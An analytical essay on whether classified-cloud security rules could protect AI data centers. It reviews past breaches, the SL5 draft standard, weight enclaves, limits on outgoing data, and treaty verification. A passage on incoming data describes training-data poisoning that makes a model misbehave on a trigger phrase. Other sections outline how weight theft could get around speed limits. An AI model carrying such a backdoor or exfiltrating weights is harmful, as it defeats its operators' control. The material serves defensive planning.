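When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and log in without a password.

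In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen key to read mail at 22 organizations. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

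The attack depended on two mistakes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, so the key still worked. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too.

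The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the breach. The department's security staff had written their own alert using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. The Commerce Department didn't have that license, so it couldn't see what the hackers had done before Microsoft turned on the log for it.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key but still didn't know the answer when the board reported. In September 2023, it had said the key probably came from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

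US agencies described the stolen mail as unclassified. A classified region would have blocked the last step of the attack, because a forged token is useless to someone who can't connect to the mail server. Nobody knows how the key was stolen, so it is impossible to judge whether a classified region would have prevented that theft. Microsoft presumably uses separate keys in its classified regions, but it may well use much of the same software to check tokens. An air gap keeps most attackers from reaching a flaw in that software but doesn't fix it.

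The Cyber Safety Review Board also mentioned a separate breach, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Hackers working for another state had gained access to some of the company's source code and internal systems. Reading source code can help an attacker find flaws, including in products that Microsoft later installs in classified regions.

### SolarWinds and the spy agencies' open-source system

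The SolarWinds attackers hid a back door in a genuine, signed software update, a route that an air gap leaves open. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), the Russian foreign intelligence service was inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, almost two years before anyone discovered the attack.

The government systems known to have been breached in the SolarWinds attack were unclassified. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that Microsoft told several agencies that hackers had breached their unclassified systems. The Justice Department said the intruders had reached about 3 percent of its staff's email accounts but no classified systems, according to PubKGroup's *DOJ, Federal Courts, Other Agencies Targeted by SolarWinds*.

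The altered update could still have entered a classified region, but this attack would probably have failed there because the back door needed instructions from the internet.

Six affected agencies told GAO that they hadn't kept enough network data to work out what the intruders did, according to extracts published by House Oversight Democrats (2022). Without that data, an agency can report only that it found no sign of further damage. GAO also warned that the intruders might still have hidden access, SC Media reported.

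In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies found a breach in a system that analyzes public information. People familiar with the matter said it hadn't put classified material at risk, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The hackers were thought to have used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released that year for cyberdefense and others adapted for attacks. Investigators didn't at first know who was responsible, but by December 4 officials were "quite confident" that the hackers had links to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that officials have also tied Artex to a breach at the FBI. How the hackers got in isn't public,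 so it's unclear whether an air gap would have stopped them.

These cases offer some evidence that the classified regime works. Foreign states want what US intelligence agencies know, and they have repeatedly broken into unclassified systems at those agencies and other departments. The classified regions should be more attractive targets, yet none is known to have been breached. But the government has far more unclassified systems to attack, and officials can discuss breaches of those systems much more freely.

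### How little silence proves

A clean record means more the longer it lasts and the more regions it covers. The table therefore counts region-years, where one region-year is one region running for one year. The count runs up to December 5, 2026, and assumes that Amazon's first three regions each opened in the middle of the year.

| Regions | Counted from | Region-years |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Top Secret-East | Mid-2014 | 12.4 |
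| Amazon Secret-East | Mid-2017 | 9.4 |
| Amazon Top Secret-West | Mid-2021 | 5.4 |
| Amazon Secret-West | October 22, 2025 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft Secret, two regions | Start of 2020 (assumed) | 13.8 |
| Microsoft Top Secret, two regions (assumed) | August 16, 2021 | 10.6 |
| **Total** | | **52.7** |

The count leaves out Google and Oracle, which don't publish enough dates and numbers, and Microsoft's possible third Secret region. Including them might add 20 region-years. A round figure of 50 is accurate enough for what follows.

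Suppose that breaches happen at random, at a steady rate of *r* per region-year. The chance of seeing none in *n* region-years is then e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is:

r = 3/n

With 50 region-years, the bound is 6 percent a year, or one breach per region about every 17 years. With 70, it would be about 4 percent.

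This assumes that the public hears about every breach. If only a share *p* of breaches becomes public, the bound rises to:

r = 3/(np)

The bound on the yearly breach rate per region is 12 percent if half of all breaches become public, and 60 percent if a tenth do. At 60 percent, foreign states could have broken in 30 times over the 50 region-years, and there would still be a one-in-20 chance that none of those breaches had become public.

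Someone has to detect a breach before anyone can disclose it, so *p* is the share of breaches that operators detect multiplied by the share of those that become public. If operators detect half of all breaches and a fifth of those become public, *p* is 0.1. Neither share is known for classified regions, but other cases suggest that both could be low.

The Cloud One hackers may have gone undetected for more than six months, the SolarWinds intruders for almost two years, and the bugged typewriters in Moscow for about eight years. Classified regions may have better monitoring than any of those victims had, but they would also attract more careful attackers.

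The Pentagon took nearly two years to describe the agent.btz worm publicly. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified, and the public got a redacted copy and a short notice.

Secrets about classified systems sometimes come out quickly. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that the NSA's internal classified network had been down for days the week before, though officials said an attack wasn't the cause. Spying is harder to detect than an outage, which hundreds or thousands of people notice, because a good spy leaves the network running normally.

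### What "upper bound" means here

The true rate could exceed the upper bound of 6 percent. If it were exactly 6 percent, a record this clean would still occur one time in 20. The calculation is also not evidence that the rate is near 6 percent, since the same record would be even more likely if the rate were zero.

The version that includes *p*, the share of breaches that become public, is weaker still. Its figure of 60 percent is an upper bound only if *p* is at least one in 10, which is a guess. If *p* were one in 100, the bound would be six breaches per region per year, and without a minimum for *p* there is no upper bound.

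The formula also treats region-years as independent. But regions run by the same company share software, suppliers and administrators' habits, so one tampered update could compromise all of them at once. Counting years per company is more cautious. Amazon has about 12.4 and Microsoft about 6.9, which gives 19.3 company-years and an upper bound of about 16 percent on the annual chance of a breach, even if every breach becomes public.

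Recent years are also weaker evidence, because a breach from last spring might not be public yet. If breaches take two years to become public, the last two years of each region's operation provide no evidence. Excluding them leaves about 38 region-years and raises the bound from 6 percent to 8 percent.

The rate may also change over time. Attackers now have AI tools such as Artex that didn't exist when most of these regions opened, so a low rate in the past wouldn't guarantee a low one in 2027.

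The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody outside government knows how often foreign states have tried to break in. A region that had defeated 100 serious attacks would have the same clean record as one that nobody had attacked. Deliberate tests would avoid this problem because the testers know how many attempts they made. If ten skilled teams tried independently and all failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that such an attempt succeeds would be 26 percent. That result would be modest and wouldn't cover a state's top-priority operation, but it would measure the defenses directly.

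### How the government guards nuclear material

The government protects plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons much more heavily than classified data. At sites that store these materials, planners begin with a "design basis threat," a written description of the attackers that the guards must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and possible help from an insider. The government uses this description, whose details are classified, to decide how many guards a site needs and how to arm them.

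The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, publishes an outline of its own design basis threat, the attack that plants must be able to defend against. The outline describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may work in several teams, and may have explosives, vehicle bombs and inside help. The commission has long required power plants to keep at least ten armed responders on site, and it tests the plants' defenses with mock attacks.

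ICD 705 and its specifications don't define the attacker that guards must be able to defeat. Officials can therefore check whether guards arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, but not whether they would win. NNSA guards its weapons material against a defined threat, yet it now keeps Secret weapons information in a cloud environment set up with Amazon. The published construction standard for such a cloud doesn't require an armed force sized to any particular attacker.

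Armed guards can also fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building full of highly enriched uranium. They had time to paint slogans and hammer on the wall before a guard stopped them. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some cameras had been broken for months and that guards had become used to false alarms. The activists didn't get inside, but professional attackers would have used that time to try to break in.

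Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that some former officials and industry insiders think data-center security should be closer to that of nuclear plants. This would help against sabotage and intruders stealing drives or chips, but much less against ordinary espionage. Stealing uranium means carrying it past guards, whereas data can leave through a cable or in an employee's memory. An operator worried mainly about data theft would probably gain more from spending the money on checking updates and limiting what each administrator can access.

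A federal regulation exempts even nuclear plant operators from designing their plants to withstand attacks by a foreign enemy. Defending against such attacks is the military's responsibility.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

In early March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, drones hit several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, as well as water damage from firefighting.

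Two of the damaged sites were in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Six months later, Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three availability zones there. The strikes had damaged several zones in Bahrain and effectively taken the whole region offline. Haranas also quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had restored operations in other regions, from backups or data they could still reach.

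These were ordinary commercial regions, but classified ones use the same design. Availability zones protect customers well against accidents, because a fire or power failure in one building rarely affects another, but an attacker can hit several buildings on the same day. Distance between regions protects much better against such an attack, and Amazon and Microsoft put their classified regions hundreds of miles apart.

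A customer with Top Secret data, however, has far fewer places to go, because it can't move to a commercial region. If it uses Amazon, it has one other Top Secret region, which may not have enough idle servers for everyone who suddenly needs them.

ICD 705 hardly addresses attacks from the air. It doesn't require a blast-resistant roof or any defense against aircraft, and three layers of wallboard won't stop a drone carrying explosives. After a strike, uncleared firefighters might have to enter the hall, where drives holding classified data could be lying in the rubble.

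Operators can do little on their own to protect data centers from air strikes. Brian Levine, a former Justice Department cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that there is a "minimal number of things" they can do against a bomb from a fighter jet. The United Arab Emirates is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

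Classified regions in the United States are much farther from hostile forces, and their undisclosed addresses may help a little, though a large data center is hard to hide from satellites. Distance is less reliable protection than it used to be. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, parked the trucks near Russian air bases thousands of kilometers from the front, and used the drones to destroy or damage bombers there. An attacker who knew a data center's location could try the same.

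### The regime against each route

The table rates the regime against a capable foreign state. "Strong" means the state would probably have to find another route, "partial" means the regime makes the attack harder or limits the loss, and "weak" means a determined state could probably succeed. The last column rates the public evidence behind each judgment, almost none of which comes from inside a classified region.

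| Attack route | What the regime does | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider entry over the internet | Removes the direct connection; attackers must first reach a classified network | Strong | Fair: the 2023 email theft needed internet access, but the agent.btz worm reached SIPRNet without it |
| Outsider entry into the building | Detects intruders and delays them by minutes | Partial against stealth, weak against an armed team | Good on the rules, poor on the guards at actual sites |
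| Emissions | Uses distance, filters and sometimes shielding, as a specialist decides | Partial | Poor: no public measurements from a classified server hall |
| Insider | Vets staff and monitors them; access limits vary | Partial | Good: several cleared people have stolen secrets, though not from a cloud region as far as is known |
| Update path | Checks signatures and scans files at the boundary | Weak | Fair: SolarWinds and Stuxnet both used valid signatures, but providers don't publish their own checks |
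| Hardware | Bans some suppliers, requires supply chain plans and tests parts | Partial against tampering in transit, weak against a corrupt factory | Mixed: good for interception in transit, mostly laboratory work for altered chips |
| Military attack | Spreads copies across distant regions; the buildings have no required protection | Weak for the building, partial for the data | Good: the 2026 strikes destroyed access to data in similar commercial sites |

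## Whether large AI clusters can be built to this standard

An AI company that copied a classified region exactly would also copy its weak defenses against tampered updates, altered chips and disloyal staff. The SL5 draft standard is the most complete attempt to adapt the security of classified regions to AI and close some of those gaps. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI laboratories. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

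Thiergart and colleagues updated the text on June 4, 2026, but it is still version 0.1. Its 43 controls cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The complete version will build on IL6, the Defense Department's Secret level.

The draft assumes an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect a model at that stage to be worth more inside the laboratory than as a product, which gives foreign states a strong reason to steal or sabotage it. They also want to protect the model's inputs and outputs, because an attacker could plant a back door through the training data or use the model's answers to train a copy.

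### What the draft borrows and changes

| Part | Classified region | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Building | ICD 705 | The parts of ICD 705 that fit the threat |
| Approval of the building | Government official | The company's own security chief or site security manager |
| Entrances | Approved door, lock and access control | Mantraps, which are paired interlocking doors with sensors to catch anyone following |
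| Emissions | A TEMPEST specialist decides | Shielded building, plus shielded racks for systems that process protected weights |
| Staff | Government clearance | Private vetting in five tiers |
| Network links to the outside | Government classified networks | None |

The laboratory has to decide which parts of ICD 705 it needs, based on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

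The shielded racks go well beyond the government's rules for buildings. They must reduce signals by 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of the power gets through. The target for new SCIFs is 40 decibels, which lets through a million times more.

Approval is weaker than in the classified system because the person who certifies the building works for the company that wants it open. A government official can have a similar conflict of interest but doesn't answer to the company's chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

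### Weight enclaves and signed code

The draft puts the most valuable models in "weight enclaves," which are isolated networks within a larger air-gapped network. Any system that needs direct access to the weights, including those that train or run a model, has to be in an enclave. Nothing may run there until staff have tested and digitally signed it, and researchers can't type code into the machines as they go.

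The rules for the larger network are looser. AI models can write and run their own experiments there without full human review, provided the experiments stay in confined environments with few privileges. A researcher could try an idea on a less sensitive model in the larger network, submit the code for testing in the enclave, and receive the results later. The signature on the code proves only that the reviewers approved it, so it doesn't help if they missed something harmful.

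Inside an enclave, the AI chip has to protect the weights even from its own server. It decrypts them only within itself, stops the server from reading its memory, encrypts whatever it sends to neighboring chips, and runs only signed code. The draft also calls for protection against physical attacks on the chip, such as erasing its secrets when it detects tampering.

Checking each operation separately isn't enough, because an attacker who controlled the server might combine approved operations, such as copying and converting numbers, in an order that leaked the weights. The chip could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved sequence, or engineers could merge many operations into one block and check the whole block.

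Current chips don't do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't require trusting the main processor, so the idea seems workable. But security features take years to develop, and buyers can influence a chip only before its maker finalizes the design. A laboratory that wants such chips in 2028 probably needs to be negotiating with the makers already.

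### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft's most distinctive measure limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This works because model weights are much larger than most of the files that companies protect. Even if a laboratory missed malware or a disloyal administrator, hardware that physically can't send data quickly would slow the theft of the weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, discussed the same idea.

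The time needed to steal a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. For a 2-terabyte model and a link of 1 megabit per second:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days

A thief who tried to avoid notice by using only a tenth of the link would need about five years. The updated rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, lets each operator choose its own limit, and the table shows the trade-off. The smaller model is the same model with each number stored in a quarter of the space, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate but may be good enough for a thief.

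| Limit per second | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 0.5 terabytes | Data allowed out per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabits | 5 years | 15 months | 1 gigabyte |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 46 days | 11 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits | 19 days | 5 days | 108 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits | 2 days | 11 hours | 1,080 gigabytes |

At about six bytes per word, the 1-megabit link can carry 1.8 billion words a day. That should be enough for a research staff, and the operator can reduce the traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

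A strict limit on outgoing data would not leave enough capacity for a popular chatbot. If 100 million people each received 1,000 words a day, the answers would total 600 gigabytes a day before compression. A link that could carry them could also carry the full model out in just over three days. The limit therefore suits models that a laboratory keeps for its own research. It gives little protection if the laboratory also runs a copy of the same model in an ordinary data center.

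A thief could get around the limit by stealing a drive, or speed up the theft by using several enclaves at once. If ten enclaves held the same model, malware could send a tenth of it from each and finish in 19 days. The thief would then still have to get the data out of the larger air-gapped network.

The limit does not protect a research idea that fits on one page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

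### Training across several sites

Companies sometimes spread training over several data centers because one site can't get enough power or cooling. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, gives the example of Microsoft, which connects distant sites with dedicated fiber so they can train a model together almost in real time.

For protected models, the SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to be in a single facility and prohibits direct network links between enclaves. Data too large to transfer under the draft's speed limit has to be moved on encrypted drives.

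If the sites had to exchange 2 terabytes of updates after every training step, one exchange over the 1-megabit link would take 185 days. A courier who carried the same data once a day would match the average speed of a 185-megabit link, but the sites could exchange updates only 100 times in a 100-day run. Ordinary training needs at least tens of thousands of exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some forms of training might manage with one exchange a day, but they call the example speculative and acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible.

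A laboratory that followed the draft would therefore need one site large enough for the whole training run. Such a site is harder to power, and a single drone attack or act of sabotage could stop all the training.

The draft appears to be stricter than government practice on long encrypted lines, which classified regions use to send secrets. It allows these lines only for the larger network and requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series. Traffic from an enclave must travel in a hardened or alarmed conduit as soon as it leaves the protected area, even if it is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether several layers of encryption could make a long line safe enough for weights. If they decide it could, training across sites might become practical again.

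### Vetting without a government

The five vetting tiers run from ordinary employees to the custodians who control the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. For the top two tiers, it also interviews the employee and their references.

Employees with more access have more obligations. Those in the third tier must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth must also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company repeats the checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest.

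Under the draft, only custodians may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights. The draft requires more on this point than Amazon or Oracle advertises for its classified regions.

But the company still lacks the government's powers to investigate. An updated version of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, therefore lets laboratories choose between the private tiers and a formal partnership in which the government does the vetting. The task force says the partnership would give the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority.

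State privacy laws are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure companies can monitor staff closely enough in Illinois or in California, where several leading AI laboratories are based. They also haven't worked out how to screen foreign citizens and staff in other countries to an equivalent standard.

A laboratory that adopted government clearances would have to keep most of its foreign researchers away from its best models. Those researchers could write code for cleared colleagues to run, but the colleagues might not understand it, just as Microsoft's digital escorts didn't understand the commands they entered. If the laboratory vetted staff privately instead, it could give the foreign researchers access, but it would know less about them.

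### Suppliers and incoming data

For hardware, the draft mostly refers operators to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk. Among other things, they should use several suppliers for each critical part where possible, and inspect those parts before use and periodically afterward, for instance with X-rays and electrical tests. If no supplier is safe enough, they should develop the part themselves.

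This advice is hard to follow for AI chips because very few companies make them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that having so few vendors weakens buyers' bargaining power. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that someone who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They ask chip makers to guard against this throughout design and production, but the laboratory would still depend on the maker to do so.

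The draft also treats incoming data as part of the supply chain. A document planted in the training data could train a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, and a tampered program could mislead an AI system that reviews code. All outside data therefore goes to a physically separate area, where software screens it and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Staff record which version of the software screened each item so that they can scan it again when the software improves.

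Thiergart and colleagues say that today's detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The draft therefore narrows and slows the import route but does not remove the weakness that the SolarWinds and Stuxnet attacks exploited.

### Heat and power through a shielded wall

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which has to leave the shielded building. Cooling the 100-megawatt hall from the cost example with air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius would take about 5,500 cubic meters of air per second. At 10 meters per second, that air would need almost 9,000 of the largest ducts that ICD 705 allows without bars.

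Shielding the openings restricts airflow. Builders can cover them with honeycomb panels of narrow metal tubes, which let air through but block radio waves too long to fit. To stop waves at 10 gigahertz, the top of the range the SL5 draft covers, each tube must be less than about 1.8 centimeters wide.

Water is much more practical. For the same rise in temperature, 1.6 cubic meters of water per second would carry away all the heat, and a pipe about 80 centimeters wide could supply that flow at 3 meters per second. The densest AI racks already use liquid cooling. The pipes still have to cross the shield, so builders need to keep them from carrying signals out.

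Every power cable needs a filter where it enters the shield. At 480 volts, a common supply voltage for large American buildings, delivering 100 megawatts takes about 120,000 amperes in each phase. Bringing the power in at 13,800 volts cuts the current to about 4,200 amperes, but the transformers then have to be inside the shield, where only vetted or escorted technicians can repair them.

Shielded racks add work because each one has its own openings for power, coolant and data. At 72 chips per rack, the example's 50,000 chips would fill about 700 racks. Opening a rack to replace a chip also breaks its shield. At the failure rate Meta reported, the hall would have about 12 chip faults a day. If one in ten needed a new chip, staff would have to open a rack at least once on most days.

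These problems look expensive but not impossible to solve. The harder question is how much shielding is enough. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against attacks that read its emissions. Chip makers keep their designs secret, so independent researchers can't easily measure the danger. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding.

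### Traffic that nobody can inspect

A company usually watches for intruders at the edge of its network, where a firewall can examine what enters and leaves. In an AI cluster, most traffic passes between chips inside the building. The chips write directly into one another's memory to save time, which leaves no obvious place for a firewall. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a company that trains a leading model in its own data center. It concluded that the standards weren't designed for that purpose, and that many of the inspection points they rely on don't exist in such a cluster.

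The SL5 draft requires the links between chips to be encrypted, which protects the data from someone who taps a cable but also hides it from the defender's own monitors. The draft relies on controlling which code can run and how much data can leave, rather than on monitoring that traffic.

Frequent hardware failures add to the risk. Guo and Tomlinson write that faults occur daily and sometimes hourly in large AI data centers, and warn that one failed machine can halt a training run that takes several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints so they can restart. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so every place that stores one needs the same protection as the enclave.

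Faults could also hide sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that produce wrong answers without warning. An attacker who introduced small errors that looked like those of a defective chip might damage a model for some time before anyone suspected sabotage.

The servers' management controllers are another weak point because they communicate over a separate network. An intruder on that network could spread to much of the cluster. IAPS warns that a thief could also send weights out through it, so limiting only the main link's speed wouldn't be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network and protecting it as strictly as anything else on the site.

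### RAND's judgment, two years on

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was still out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, presents an SL5 design for data centers that only run finished models and concludes that companies can build them now with proven technology.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes. Engineers prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. Users have to accept limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

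This is an important change, but RAND is still asking others to start on detailed designs and prototypes, so it hasn't shown that a finished site would withstand an attack by a state. Fixed software also makes the design a poor fit for a research laboratory, which changes its code constantly.

Work on research clusters is at an earlier stage. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading laboratories and is aiming for 2028. That date matches the three-year target Thiergart (2025) set in *Security* in May 2025.

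Clusters built to this standard may be needed before they are ready. OpenAI has said it expects to build automated AI researchers by 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5.

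### What governments and companies are building

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for military and intelligence data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. It recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST work with industry on new technical standards for these data centers, and that agencies adopt classified computing for AI.

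Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is part of NIST's response. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to related work. It offers an analysis with basic recommendations, not binding rules, so the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) overstates the draft's role when it says that the draft implements the plan's call for standards. The draft suggests limiting the speed of data entering and leaving some high-security sites, much as the SL5 draft does for enclaves. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026.

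The missing parts came up at a July workshop that NIST organized with the Defense Department's supercomputing program, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, on a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3, and on "AI705," an adaptation of ICD 705 for leading AI data centers. This would fit IAPS's advice to begin with a standard based on today's best practices and add protection against states in later phases.

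National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), from early June 2026, could help with vetting. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." The SL5 Task Force wants this kind of partnership, but it depends on companies volunteering, and the memorandum can't by itself create the new legal powers the task force thinks may be necessary.

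Government help could also bring restrictions. Just Security cites a report in *The Information* that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

CoreWeave's plan with Leidos is the closest commercial project to a classified AI cluster. It avoids self-certification, because the data centers would have SCIF accreditation. But accreditation requires government work, so a laboratory couldn't simply rent such a site for its private research. The companies also announced a classified cloud rather than an SL5 one, and SCIF accreditation doesn't require weight enclaves, speed limits or chips that protect their contents from the server.

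Amazon plans to build nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity, much more than the 100 megawatts in the example. If Amazon builds a large share of it in the Secret and Top Secret regions, the project will show whether officials can accredit AI clusters at scale, but not whether researchers can develop a leading model inside one.

### Would it slow research too much?

The main objection to the classified model is that a laboratory under these rules would fall behind its competitors. Researchers would have to work in shielded rooms without phones or direct internet access, and wait for reviewers to sign their code. Suppose a researcher normally runs five experiments a day on a protected model, each based on the last. If approving each experiment took a full working day, a week's experiments would take five weeks.

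Supporters reply that most research doesn't need the protected weights and can continue in the larger network, where the rules are looser. They also argue that AI systems can do research inside an air gap and, unlike human staff, don't need to leave or use a phone, and that a laboratory gains little from moving faster if a foreign state steals the result.

*Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) reports some progress in reconciling the two sides. Comer and Young used a method from safety engineering to plan an AI data center that could resist attack by a state, and found that considering users' needs settled some disputes about security. They also found that accurate results required subject specialists, so the exercise doesn't show how much time a real laboratory would lose.

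The reply is convincing for running finished models, since Microsoft brought GPT-5.2 into a Top Secret cloud within five weeks. It is less convincing for work that needs direct access to the weights, such as interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally and can reveal dangerous behavior. Strict enclaves would slow this safety research along with everything else.

As a compromise, the SL5 Task Force proposes preparing the buildings and chips early but imposing the full restrictions only when a laboratory decides it needs them. But a contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes, on average, about two months longer than the task force allows for the whole switch, so a laboratory that wanted cleared researchers would have to start vetting them well before it decided to use SL5.

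## Whether it could guard AI compute under regulation or treaty

The SL5 draft assumes that the laboratory running a cluster wants to protect it. A classified region's security depends on the same assumption about its operator and on trust in the US government. Chips whose use is restricted by law or treaty may need protection from both the operator and the government.

How much of the classified regime carries over depends on who might break the rules:

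| Situation | Suspects | Guards | Inspectors | What inspectors may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state licenses a domestic cluster | The company, plus foreign spies | The company's, under state supervision | The state's regulator | Almost everything, with protection for trade secrets |
| Exported chips sit in an allied or third country | The operator and perhaps the host government | The operator's or the host's | The exporting government or an agreed auditor | The chips' number, location and users |
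| Rival states verify limits on each other | The host government and its companies, plus the inspectors as possible spies | The host's, alongside the inspectors' own seals and cameras | The rival state or an international agency | Only what both sides have agreed |

### Licensing a domestic cluster

If a government required companies to have a license to train large AI models, it could make approval of the data center a condition of the license, with the same plan reviews and inspections that a SCIF goes through. It could also vet the staff and prosecute anyone who lied to it.

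The record-keeping rules would also work for AI data centers. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires SCIFs to keep visitor logs and alarm records for two years, along with records of who holds each access card and when they enter. A regulator could compare these with delivery records to see whether anyone had moved chips in or out. A SCIF's own security officer keeps its records, so the regulator would need copies that the company couldn't edit.

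A precedent for resident inspectors would have to come from other industries, because officials need to review a SCIF only once every five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, and US meat inspectors work inside slaughterhouses.

Occasional visits wouldn't be enough for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach that limit. The 50,000-chip hall from the cost example could reach it in less than six hours, if its chips were H100s and worked together as efficiently. A national license might set a higher limit, but even a run 100 times as large would take only about 23 days, so monthly inspections could miss it.

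ICD 705 doesn't help a regulator verify what the computers are calculating, because a SCIF inspector checks walls, locks and alarms. The regulator would need a record of every large job and some independent way to check it. A power meter that only the inspectors controlled would be a simple start. If the company reported that half its chips were idle while the hall drew full power, the inspectors would know something was wrong.

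A state doesn't have to negotiate access to sites on its own territory, and it can grant its own inspectors security clearances. The security regime for classified cloud regions is therefore a good model for a domestic license, provided the regulator also continuously monitors what the chips do.

### Chips in an allied or third country

A government that exports AI chips may worry that the buyer will resell them or rent them to a banned customer, perhaps with the host government's help. The operator may be an American company, but its site is subject to another country's laws.

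Amazon already has contracts for highly secure clouds under such conditions. It is building Australia's Top Secret cloud, and the *Financial Times* reported in October 2021 that Britain's three main intelligence agencies had hired it to host top-secret material. The newspaper said the data would stay in Britain and Amazon would not have access to it. These deals show that allies will trust an American company with their secrets. But the host government is also the customer, and no public description of either deal mentions a US right to inspect how that government uses the machines.

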